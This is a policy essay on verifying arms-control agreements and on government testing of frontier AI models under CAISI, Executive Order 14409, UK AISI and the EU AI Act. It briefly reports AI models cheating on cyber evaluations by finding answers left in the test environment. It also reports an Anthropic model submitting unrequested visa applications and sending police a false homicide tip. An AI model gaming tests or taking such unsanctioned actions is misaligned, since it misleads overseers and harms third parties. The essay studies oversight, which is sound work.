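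The US Air Force's monitoring centre accepted in 1977 that it needed a correction, but it chose one only about half as large as the data suggested, to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. As a result, a legal Soviet test close to the limit could easily register as a violation. This account comes from *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), which is strongly critical of American policy. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. But the paper gives the technical basis for its criticism in some detail, and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment came to similar conclusions about the measurements in 1988.

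Officials described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some officials told Congress that the Soviets could therefore test at 300 kilotons without being caught. But a 300-kiloton explosion would read as 150 or less only about once in 40 times, and because the Soviets couldn't control the direction of the error, it would read as 600 or more just as often.

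Better data would have shrunk the error anyway. If scientists combine n independent kinds of seismic measurement, each uncertain by a factor of two, the combined uncertainty is a factor of

2^(1/√n)

which is about 1.6 for two kinds and 1.5 for three. An exchange of yields from past tests would also have removed much of the doubt about the rock. The two governments had agreed in the 1970s to make this exchange when they ratified the treaty. The United States put off ratification, and the exchange did not take place until June 1988.

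President Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. The speed at which the cable shortens shows how fast the shock is spreading, and the technicians use this to calculate the yield. The administration claimed accuracy to within a factor of 1.3. *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal *Science*, presented the case for the change, which was that seismic measurements from far away were not accurate enough for effective verification. But at the usual depth, an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb changes the CORRTEX estimate by about 50 kilotons.

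In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other bring its own equipment to one nuclear test. Seven Soviet scientists were living at the Nevada site by May to prepare, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Detonated at Nevada Site*, and several dozen came for the test in August. The Americans took their cable to Kazakhstan for the Soviet test in September.

At the Nevada test, the American CORRTEX method reportedly measured a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which, taken literally, was over the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations measured the same explosion at 140 kilotons. The State Department said the test conformed to the limit, and the chief American negotiator said neither side had a problem with it. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the supposedly unreliable seismic method had given the right answer.

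The two measurements agree well enough. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a true yield of 140 kilotons could produce a CORRTEX reading from about 108 to 182 kilotons. A country that tests right up to the limit will inevitably produce a few readings slightly above it, as American scientists had been telling their government about the Soviet tests. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimated the yield of the explosion in Kazakhstan at 118 kilotons, using recordings from four stations within 750 kilometres. The estimate was based on waves that travel through the Earth's crust and so avoid most of the deeper hot rock that had distorted the Nevada comparison.

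One explosion at each site could not prove that either method was accurate in general, but it gave the two sides a common reference point for their arguments and experience of working at each other's most secret sites. In 1990 they agreed new verification rules that allowed both methods, and the US Senate approved the treaty that September. In its compliance report that year, the US government no longer described violations as "likely" and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the treaty's limit.

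Outsiders had a harder time judging. According to van der Vink and Paine, the United States refused to release the yields that the Soviets had handed over, although the Soviets had agreed to publication. The former American negotiator told a court that the two sides had never agreed to release them.

American motives for the experiment are also in some doubt. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post dealing with nuclear arms control, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw the limitations of CORRTEX as advantages. The method works only when a country announces a test and lets visitors drill beside it, so it cannot be used to police a complete ban, and working on it took time away from negotiating one. The Soviets may also have had mixed motives. A Soviet foreign ministry official later said that Moscow had gone along partly to avoid offending Washington while seeking agreements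 on other weapons.

### The trilateral process: laboratories and drug factories

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides for no inspections. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, defected to Britain and described a huge secret Soviet programme run behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. Visitors then had to check whether it had stopped.

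American and British experts had already toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. At one they saw a steel chamber that looked suited to testing explosive germ weapons. At another, a staff member let slip that staff there worked with smallpox, which by international agreement only one laboratory in Moscow and one in Atlanta were supposed to hold. Their hosts either gave an innocent explanation for each discovery or withdrew the remark.

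Soviet experts visited four American sites that December. One of the experts was Ken Alibek, a senior figure in Biopreparat who defected the next year. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he says he saw no sign of an American weapons programme, but that officials at home wanted a report saying the group had found one. A defector has reasons to tell the story this way, but his account fits the later Russian position.

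In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on much wider access. Visitors could go to any non-military biological site at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. The visits would begin in Russia, followed by comparable visits to the other two countries. Visits to military sites would come later, under rules still to be negotiated.

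On paper, the arrangement allowed more access than anything in the Vienna Document. American and British teams visited several Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994, including a veterinary vaccine complex at Pokrov, east of Moscow. They reported production capacity and reinforced buildings that a maker of animal vaccines had no obvious need for. They found no weapon and no proof that anyone was still working on one.

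It isn't clear what could have settled the matter. The same fermenters can grow vaccine strains and anthrax. A plant can destroy its cultures in hours and grow new ones from a vial, so inspectors have no stockpile to count, as they do with missiles. Spare capacity might be left over from the old programme, a reserve for a new one, or just the result of Soviet planning. In its official account of its past work, submitted in 1992, Russia admitted to offensive research but not to the large-scale production that the defectors described. The visitors therefore had no accepted record of the old programme to compare with what they saw, and couldn't tell whether it had shrunk.

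The return visits made things worse. In 1994 Russian teams chose to visit several places, including sites owned by the American drug company Pfizer. The US Army had built one of these sites, in Vigo County, Indiana, to make biological weapons during the Second World War. The Russians treated the plant as a sign that the United States had kept some capacity to make such weapons, which the Americans found absurd. Pfizer had to show foreign officials around its sites because of a Soviet programme it had nothing to do with.

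The quarrel reflected a real disagreement about fairness. Washington and London thought that Russia, having admitted to breaking the convention, now had to show that it had stopped. They saw the return visits as a courtesy that made this easier for Yeltsin to accept at home. Russian officials, particularly in the military, wanted equal treatment. If foreigners were to see their military laboratories, Russians would see an equivalent number of American and British ones, under the same presumption of suspicion. The negotiations on military sites made no progress, and the process had lapsed by about 1996. Neither Western government pushed very hard, since both wanted Yeltsin's help securing nuclear weapons and didn't want to humiliate him. Russia never opened its military's main biological centres, at Sergiev Posad, Kirov and Yekaterinburg, to the visitors.

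The suspicion remains thirty years after the process ended. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) still has a chapter on Russia and the Biological Weapons Convention, and since 2021 the department has assessed that Russia has an offensive programme. Russia accuses the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine.

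### Managed access: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, deals with much the same problem of factories that can serve two purposes. Members must declare and destroy any chemical weapons, and must declare certain civilian chemical plants. An international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks the declarations. To deal with undeclared activity, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member has no right to refuse.

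The United States had proposed something close to this in 1984, when it could expect the Soviets to reject it. After the Soviets accepted the principle in 1987, American defence and intelligence officials began to think about foreign inspectors arriving at secret aircraft plants and signals stations, and by 1991 the United States wanted weaker rules. Britain was meanwhile running practice inspections at its own sensitive sites to find out how much it could show without giving away secrets. The resulting compromise was managed access.

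The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and then has up to 108 hours to let the inspectors inside the perimeter. While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for particular banned substances or the traces they leave. It can ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden part isn't being used for anything banned.

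The limit on chemical analysis is probably the cleverest of these measures. If an instrument reports only "nerve agent" or "no nerve agent", the inspector learns whether the banned substance is present and very little about the company's products. This works because the treaty bans particular substances for which chemists have good tests. Biologists can test for anthrax too, but a positive result may not show a violation, because a vaccine laboratory may have a legitimate reason to possess it.

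Routine inspections have verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members declared, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of its share in July 2023. Inspectors knew the quantities and locations, and they stayed until they had seen the material destroyed.

The visits were much less able to show that the declarations were complete. In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. In March 2018, somebody used a Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain concluded that Russia had kept an undeclared programme. Russia denied involvement and cited the OPCW's certificate as proof that it had no chemical weapons left. The certificate was accurate, but it covered only the stocks Russia had declared.

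The negotiators had designed challenge inspections for this kind of suspicion, but neither Britain nor any other state has requested one. A government needs to know which building to name, and naming it can expose a spy or an intercepted message. The host has up to five days between being warned and having to let the inspectors in, which may be enough to move a small quantity of agent, though not always to remove every trace. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state gets a clean international report and the accuser looks foolish. The accuser may also expect a demand for an inspection of its own sites soon afterwards.

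The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request that it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters vote, so this is unlikely to be what deters governments from asking. A more important reason is that they have milder options, such as asking for clarification in private or inviting the OPCW to analyse samples from the scene of an attack, as Britain did after Salisbury. Some have also limited their own acceptance of inspections. The American law that implements the treaty, for example, lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

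The possibility of a challenge inspection may deter cheating, as defenders of the system say, but a threat that no one has carried out in almost thirty years must have lost some of its force. Treaty designers still favor challenge inspections, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes them among the ways to find hidden AI chips.

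### Does enough access to verify give away too much?

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation for these difficulties in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They ask why rivals so rarely agree to cut their arms by the same amount, when doing so should leave both about as safe as before and save them money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other would cheat, but inspection should ease that fear.

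They answer that inspection itself endangers the host. An inspector who learns enough to be sure that a state has no extra missiles may also learn where its permitted missiles are, how well it guards them and what would destroy them. Suppose, for illustration, that openness runs from 0 to 10. The visitor needs at least 6 to detect cheating in time, and the host becomes vulnerable to attack above 4. No level of openness meets both conditions, so both sides arm, even though both would have preferred an agreement. If a new technique lets the visitor detect cheating at 3, an agreement becomes possible at any level from 3 to 4.

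Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40% of all arming worldwide over two centuries. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's government feared that inspectors with enough freedom to confirm its disarmament would also learn how to locate and kill its leaders. The fear had some basis, since American intelligence did use the United Nations inspections to listen in on Iraq's security services.

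The four cases give the theory mixed support. In the Vienna Document case, it best fits the period after the invasion. Rosa Hernández suggests that Russia stopped sharing data partly because it felt insecure about its conventional forces, and a state losing men and tanks in a war has an obvious military reason not to publish a list of what remains. The theory doesn't explain why Russia refused Latvian inspectors in January 2022, when an inspection posed little danger to its forces but could have exposed the attack it was preparing. The theory covers states that refuse access to protect their defences, but aggressors also refuse it to hide their plans.

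The nuclear experiment doesn't fit well with the theory that excessive exposure prevents agreement. The visitors put instruments within metres of a bomb, where a cable can in principle pick up signals that reveal something of the weapon's design. The two governments found technical ways to limit this and reached agreement, even though the bombs were among the most secret objects either country possessed. Van der Vink and Paine blame the long delay before that on American administrations that wanted to keep testing, and point out that the institutions responsible for judging whether a test ban was verifiable opposed one. If they are right, some arms control is rare because a powerful group inside one of the governments opposes it first and argues about verification afterwards.

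Deep access to biological sites was certainly risky for the host, because drug companies had secrets to lose and military laboratories hold information about which diseases a country can't defend against. The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, saying that inspections would miss cheating and put security and business secrets at risk. This is nearly a pure case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because the visitor learns too little and the host still reveals too much. But Russia may have kept its military sites closed because they contained evidence of violations. Outsiders can't easily distinguish that motive from a legitimate fear of exposure, since Russia would have offered the same justification in either case.

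Covering a computer screen while still allowing chemical sampling removes much of the danger of an inspection and little of the evidence. Managed access of this kind is the most direct answer to Coe and Vaynman's theory, which treats the amount of openness as what matters. Using an international inspectorate instead of the rival's own officers should help for the same reason, as long as the inspectorate keeps what it learns to itself, which the one in Iraq did not. These methods make agreement possible in more cases, but how much they would help with a real suspicion is unknown because nobody has tried them in a challenge inspection.

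Vaynman and Tristan Volpe refined the argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and armed forces. Control is hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspectors then have to look closely at many sites that contain other secrets. Biology fits this description very well. A nuclear test is at the opposite extreme, because it takes place in a single underground shaft and no civilian activity at the site resembles it.

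So the trade-off in visits between rivals is mild when a narrow measurement can answer the question, but severe when visitors have to understand everything the host is doing before they can believe an innocent explanation.

### What made a visit informative

Visits worked best when there was something to measure. Measurements didn't end the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, but they let American and Soviet scientists discuss the size of the error and ways to reduce it. At Pokrov the dispute was about what a building was for, and more measurement could not have turned that into a question about the size of an error.

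These visits also took place at sites with clear boundaries. Inspectors at a chemical depot could see what went in and out, and an evaluation visit to a garrison was similarly confined to one site. An army exercise spread over several regions has no clear boundary, so Russia could argue about where one exercise ended and the next began.

Repetition helps because errors partly cancel out over many measurements, unless they all run in the same direction, as they did with the uncorrected Nevada formula. A long run of ordinary visits also gives everyone a sense of what is normal. The single explosion in Nevada could not have done this, so the ratified treaty needed continuing rights to measure.

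An agreed baseline, a shared account of what was at a site before or how instruments behave there, was the hardest thing to obtain. The superpowers had most of what they needed by 1988, after exchanging data they could have exchanged twelve years earlier. Chemical inspectors had the declared tonnages as a baseline. The biological visits had no accepted history of the Soviet programme to work from, and Russia also rejected the idea that its sites deserved more suspicion than anyone else's.

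The destruction of declared chemical stocks had all of these features, and it is the most solid result in the four cases. Evaluation visits under the Vienna Document had them too, but they verified facts such as the number of tanks in a garrison, which mattered less by 2022. Ukraine needed to know where the tanks were going. The most useful evidence the document produced on that was Russia's refusal of an inspection, which stood out because states had been accepting inspections for thirty years.

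## What do current agreements give governments and developers?

American and British testers have only voluntary access, so a developer that turns them away breaks no obligation. Russia, by contrast, was obliged to admit inspectors when it refused them in January 2022. The European Union can demand access to a model and fine a company that withholds it. But its powers apply mainly once a model is on the European market, whereas the voluntary testers often see models before release and with the safeguards off.

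### The agreements with CAISI

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting on the testing and did not include other leading developers.

The parties have since renegotiated both memoranda, and in May 2026 CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said the two older partnerships were continuing under the updated terms. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, every major American developer of frontier models now takes part. Meta was not among the five developers with agreements,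 so whether that is accurate depends on who counts as major.

NIST announced the May agreements in a short press release that does not include their text. In it, NIST says the renegotiated agreements reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, but does not list the terms that changed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much notice a developer must give of a new model, how long the testers may keep it, or how easily either side can leave.

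The release is more informative about access. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which allows for exceptions. It does not break down the 40-odd completed evaluations by company, length or type of access, so a week with an unrestricted model and an afternoon with the ordinary product could each count as one evaluation.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters for subjects such as weapons design, where the correct answer may be secret. Experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. A developer that isn't allowed to read the test questions can't train its model to pass them, but it also can't easily dispute a bad score.

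In return, developers get information and a chance to improve their products. NIST describes the improvements as voluntary, so when CAISI finds a weakness, the company decides whether to fix it. This worked well with ChatGPT Agent, where OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to fix a vulnerability that attackers could have used. It may work less well when CAISI finds that a model is too good at something dangerous, because the remedy might be to delay or restrict a product that customers want.

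CAISI's institutional position is not very secure. Tom's Hardware pointed out in May that the center had no permanent legal standing and that Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would provide it. The White House pushed out one director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. His successor, who announced the May agreements, resigned within months. A company that signs a memorandum with CAISI may therefore not know who will be interpreting it a year later.

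### Executive Order 14409

The June 2026 order on AI and security, Executive Order 14409, sets up a separate arrangement run largely by the intelligence and security agencies. A developer first asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this using a classified cyber benchmark, but must first consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the civilian cyber-defence agency.

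The "other trusted partners" who receive a covered model after the government's 30-day access period may include companies that run critical infrastructure, and the developer and the government choose them together. In the White House text, the 30 days run up to the release to these partners, though some reports, including Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describe them as running up to public release. The order sets no minimum gap between the two releases. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply.

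The order is mainly meant to prepare defenders. It calls for agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A month's head start could let them find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers have a similar model. The order provides for observation, but unlike an arms control agreement, it sets out no commitment and no response if the agencies conclude that a model is too dangerous to release.

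The order gives participating developers some protection by making the government's access subject to rules on confidentiality, insider threats, intellectual property and use of the model. It also creates a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised clients to look closely at both the protections and the clearinghouse, because the order left the details of the protections for later negotiation and a court might subpoena vulnerability data that a company had shared. The firm also expected trusted-partner status to have commercial value, since partners would get the most capable models before their competitors.

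Developers outside the United States may find the offer especially unattractive. They would be handing an unreleased model to an American signals intelligence agency for tests they can't see, and their own governments might object.

The order's disclaimer of compulsory licensing applies only to the section that creates the testing arrangement, and the government keeps its other powers. That same month, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market until the company had strengthened their security.

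### The framework nobody published

The order gave agencies 60 days to turn this outline into a working framework. On August 4, officials went through the framework in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, and told them the text would stay private. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the framework was final, but Forlini described the companies as reviewing a current draft. On September 10, CBS News reported that it was still unpublished.

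The public knows that the framework is voluntary and concerns hacking, but not where the threshold is, what a developer promises by joining, or what the government may do with a model after the 30 days. The order doesn't distinguish between closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, and open models, whose weights anybody can download. Only people who have seen the framework can say whether the framework does. The distinction matters because staged release to trusted partners makes little sense for a model whose weights will be on the internet a month later.

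Secrecy may also reduce participation. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing wouldn't opt in because they wouldn't know what they were agreeing to. Those companies are likely to be the smaller and newer ones, and government testers probably already know the least about them.

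### CAISI stops publishing

In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). The testing continued, but only people inside government received the results. The article names no officials, so it is weak evidence for who gave the instruction and why. Members of Congress began asking for the reason in August, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

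The change makes developers' own statements harder to check. In 2025 the testers at least pointed readers to Anthropic's account of their joint work. Now a company can truthfully announce that CAISI has tested its model and leave out that the model did badly. To learn that, readers would need either the report or a tester who was free to correct the company.

Developers lose out too, because public reports gave them a reputational benefit for cooperating, as Mahasenan notes. Without that benefit, companies are more likely to take part for security advice, government business or good relations with the administration. A company with a strong model and nothing to hide might even prefer publication, since an official report would help it stand out from competitors that had done worse.

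### Incident reports that are "not optional"

In October 2026 the administration began to speak of obligations. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of the company's models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website during testing, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

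The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. Its full statement, published in Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026), calls the process "not optional" but doesn't cite a law or name a penalty. The demand may still have some force. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the group's leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can already sue companies for deceptive practices.

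Incident reporting relies on the company to notice what its models have done, and doesn't give the government access to anything. Anthropic discovered these incidents only in late September, about four months after the first visa application, and took around another two weeks to tell the department. A company that monitors its models poorly would have less to report, so it might look safer. Outside auditors could help, and the signatories of the White House accord each agreed to hire one by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

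### Britain's voluntary access

UK AISI's access also depends on consent, but the British government has published more about the terms. In the 2023 paper that introduced the institute, the government said that the institute was not a regulator and would not designate any system as safe. The institute gives its findings to developers, who remain responsible for release decisions. It publishes selected results but keeps much of its method confidential so that developers can't prepare for the tests.

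The government has also published memoranda of understanding with several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and Google DeepMind that December. The memoranda are not legally binding and cover much more than testing. The one with OpenAI covers the use of AI in public services, investment in data centres, and the sharing of technical information about capabilities and security risks. Google DeepMind agreed to give British scientists priority access to some of its research tools. It also made a separate agreement with UK AISI on joint safety research, under which it shares models, data and ideas.

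These documents show what each side hopes to gain, but they don't commit a developer to submit a particular model by a particular date. Their breadth has mixed effects, because a government that wants a company's investment has a reason to avoid an awkward test report, while a company that wants public contracts has a reason to satisfy the testers. Because the documents are published, outsiders can at least see that both interests are present.

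The British arrangement also shows that a tester can publish unflattering results without driving developers away. UK AISI has done so for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and both companies have kept working with it. Its access to Claude Mythos 5.1 failed because of pressure from Washington, so that failure isn't evidence that Anthropic found publication intolerable.

### The EU's legal powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission rights that no British or American tester has. Article 91 lets the Commission require providers of general-purpose models to hand over the technical documents the Act obliges them to keep, along with any other information it needs to judge compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.

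Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the documents leave doubt about compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, which broadly means the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by sending the office an alert. The Commission can ask for access through an API, the interface that lets other software use the model, or by further technical means, including source code. It can also appoint outside experts to do the testing.

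Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding access to a model, ignoring a request for information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The last ground makes developers legally accountable for what they declare. A company that leaves an awkward test out of its answer to the Commission risks a fine, even if everything it did include was accurate.

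For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The simple inspection game gives a rough idea of the effect. If breaking a rule would bring the company €200 million and detection would cost it the full €600 million, cheating stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds 25%. (These are illustrative figures, and the Commission has to keep any fine proportionate, so a company might reasonably expect to pay much less.)

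An evaluation that finds problems can also lead to more than a fine. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, although providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. The main weakness is timing. The duties fall on companies that put models on the European market, so a developer that uses a powerful model only internally, or releases it elsewhere first, may be largely out of reach. The AI Office's right to demand documents about a model is also of little use if the office doesn't know the model exists.

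The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly fills the gap before release. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while others must show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders test their most capable models for systemic risks, as well as testing them internally. They can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for suitable evaluators (for example, through a public call lasting 20 business days) and couldn't appoint any. They must give the AI Office a report on the model that includes the evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows, or explains why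 no outsider took part.

After release, signatories also agree to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, including those with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against them for testing it. On paper, this access is about as deep as CAISI's. But the developer picks the evaluators and makes the first judgment on whether an exception applies, so much depends on how willing the AI Office is to question those choices.

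### The terms side by side

| Instrument | Legal force | Timing | Depth of access | What the developer receives | Who sees the results | After a refusal or a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | Before and after release | Models, often with safeguards reduced or removed; classified tests possible | Findings and security advice | Developer and US agencies; no public reports since June 2026 | No known penalty; developer decides what to fix |
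| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Voluntary; framework unpublished | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Covered models; details unpublished | Assessments "as appropriate", a say in choosing partners | US agencies | No penalty in the order; export controls and other powers remain |
| October 2026 demand for incident reports | "Not optional", but with no law cited | Immediately after an incident | None; the company reports on itself | Nothing stated | Government, those affected and the public | Unspecified |
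| UK AISI access and memoranda | Voluntary; memoranda published | Before and after release | Models, sometimes without safeguards; some monitoring data | Findings, joint research, wider cooperation with government | Developer and UK government; public sees selected results | No penalty |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91–93 and 101 | Binding | Mainly once a model is on the EU market | Documents, the model, source code | No exchange; a right to be heard and to appeal | Commission, under confidentiality rules | Fines; restriction or recall |
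| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Before and after release | Outside evaluators chosen by the developer | A recognised way to show compliance | Developer and AI Office; summaries public where necessary | Closer scrutiny, then the Act's penalties |

### One agency as author and judge

Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that letting the NSA's director both set and apply the threshold for a covered frontier model weakens the framework's credibility, because no outsider with the right expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. The director must consult other officials, but they have no veto.

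A mistake of this kind could easily go unnoticed. Suppose the agency's benchmark gives models poor tools, so they all score lower than they would with a capable attacker using them. A dangerous model would fall below the threshold, and the developer would not receive a request for access. The agency would have no failed test to investigate, and the developer couldn't point out the problem because it can't see the benchmark. The NSA may also want some of these models for its own operations. Its judgment could still be sound, but nobody outside the agency can confirm that.

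Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. Agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do in the federal programme for approving cloud services. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital network or a power company could tell whether it qualifies.

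This would probably help with technical errors. It would do less to limit the influence of the NSA's own interests, because under the proposal the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate the assessors, and it already sponsors several of the centres. An assessor that depends on the department for contracts is independent of Anthropic but not very independent of the department. The extra step would also take time from a review window of at most 30 days.

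The EU also concentrates power in one institution, the Commission, which helps interpret the rules, evaluates models and imposes fines. However, the Act is public, a company can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission decides on a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. A developer that disagrees with the NSA's designation can decline to take part, but has no obvious way to get it corrected.

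### The case for secrecy, and for keeping it voluntary

There are good reasons to keep the cyber benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and one that knew the exact threshold could aim for a score just below it. The tests might also reveal which weaknesses and techniques American intelligence knows about. According to Mahasenan, officials similarly argue that detailed results showing what a model can do might help hostile users as well as researchers.

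These reasons justify withholding little of the framework itself. Publishing how long the government may keep a model, who can see it, what a developer agrees to by joining, or which models were tested and when would not reveal any test questions. Forlini found no clear official explanation for withholding the text, and quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who called the decision "baffling". The administration may have reasons that it can't discuss. But Britain has published results while protecting its test methods, which suggests that a government can release some information and keep the rest secret.

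Voluntary access has advantages for testers. They can ask for something new, such as a different version of the model or the scores from an internal filter, without waiting for legislation. A company's engineers can also speak more freely when its lawyers are less worried. And a body as small as CAISI would struggle to run a compulsory system for the whole industry on its present budget.

Critics disagree about whether the American version is too lax or too coercive. McGuire considers secret and voluntary rules too weak for a technology this important, and the Congressional Research Service warns that a 30-day review may be too short to find some risks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. Ropes & Gray said, more mildly, that companies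 that stay out may face informal pressure once their competitors have joined.

Both complaints can be right, because a voluntary framework lets a determined company withhold its most worrying model, while a cautious one submits everything because it can't tell how the government would react to a refusal. The government then learns most from the developers it has least reason to worry about. Published rules would give the cautious company more certainty, but the determined one could still refuse unless Congress made testing compulsory. The Congressional Research Service lists one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

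## What can testing a model establish, and what does it miss?

UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before release and reported in April 2026 that the model had taken over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May the institute reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint of the same model. How much a government can conclude from these counts depends on what happened between each checkpoint's arrival and the report on it.

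### From checkpoint to report

Testers first have to choose a specific claim, because no test can settle whether a model is "dangerous". Most current arrangements contain few commitments to check, so testers largely decide for themselves what to ask. UK AISI asked whether Claude Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network by itself when told to and given access. Taking over the simulated network, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from scouting to full control, and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

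In the next step, elicitation, the testers give the model tools and instructions and decide how much work it may do. They measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model was still making progress at that limit, so the institute expects a higher limit would have produced better results.

A model's test results can depend heavily on how many tokens it is allowed to use. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six hacking tasks that would each take a human expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. When the testers removed the limit, it solved the sixth every time too.

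The testers then repeat the test, because a model may approach the same task differently each time. In its ten attempts at The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps is useful because a model that always fails at step 31 would otherwise get the same score as one that completes no steps.

Scoring also involves checking how the model succeeded. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer left in the test environment may get full marks without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Someone therefore has to examine the transcripts, which record what the model did. The transcript of a single attempt can run to tens of millions of tokens, so the institute has released software to help with this.

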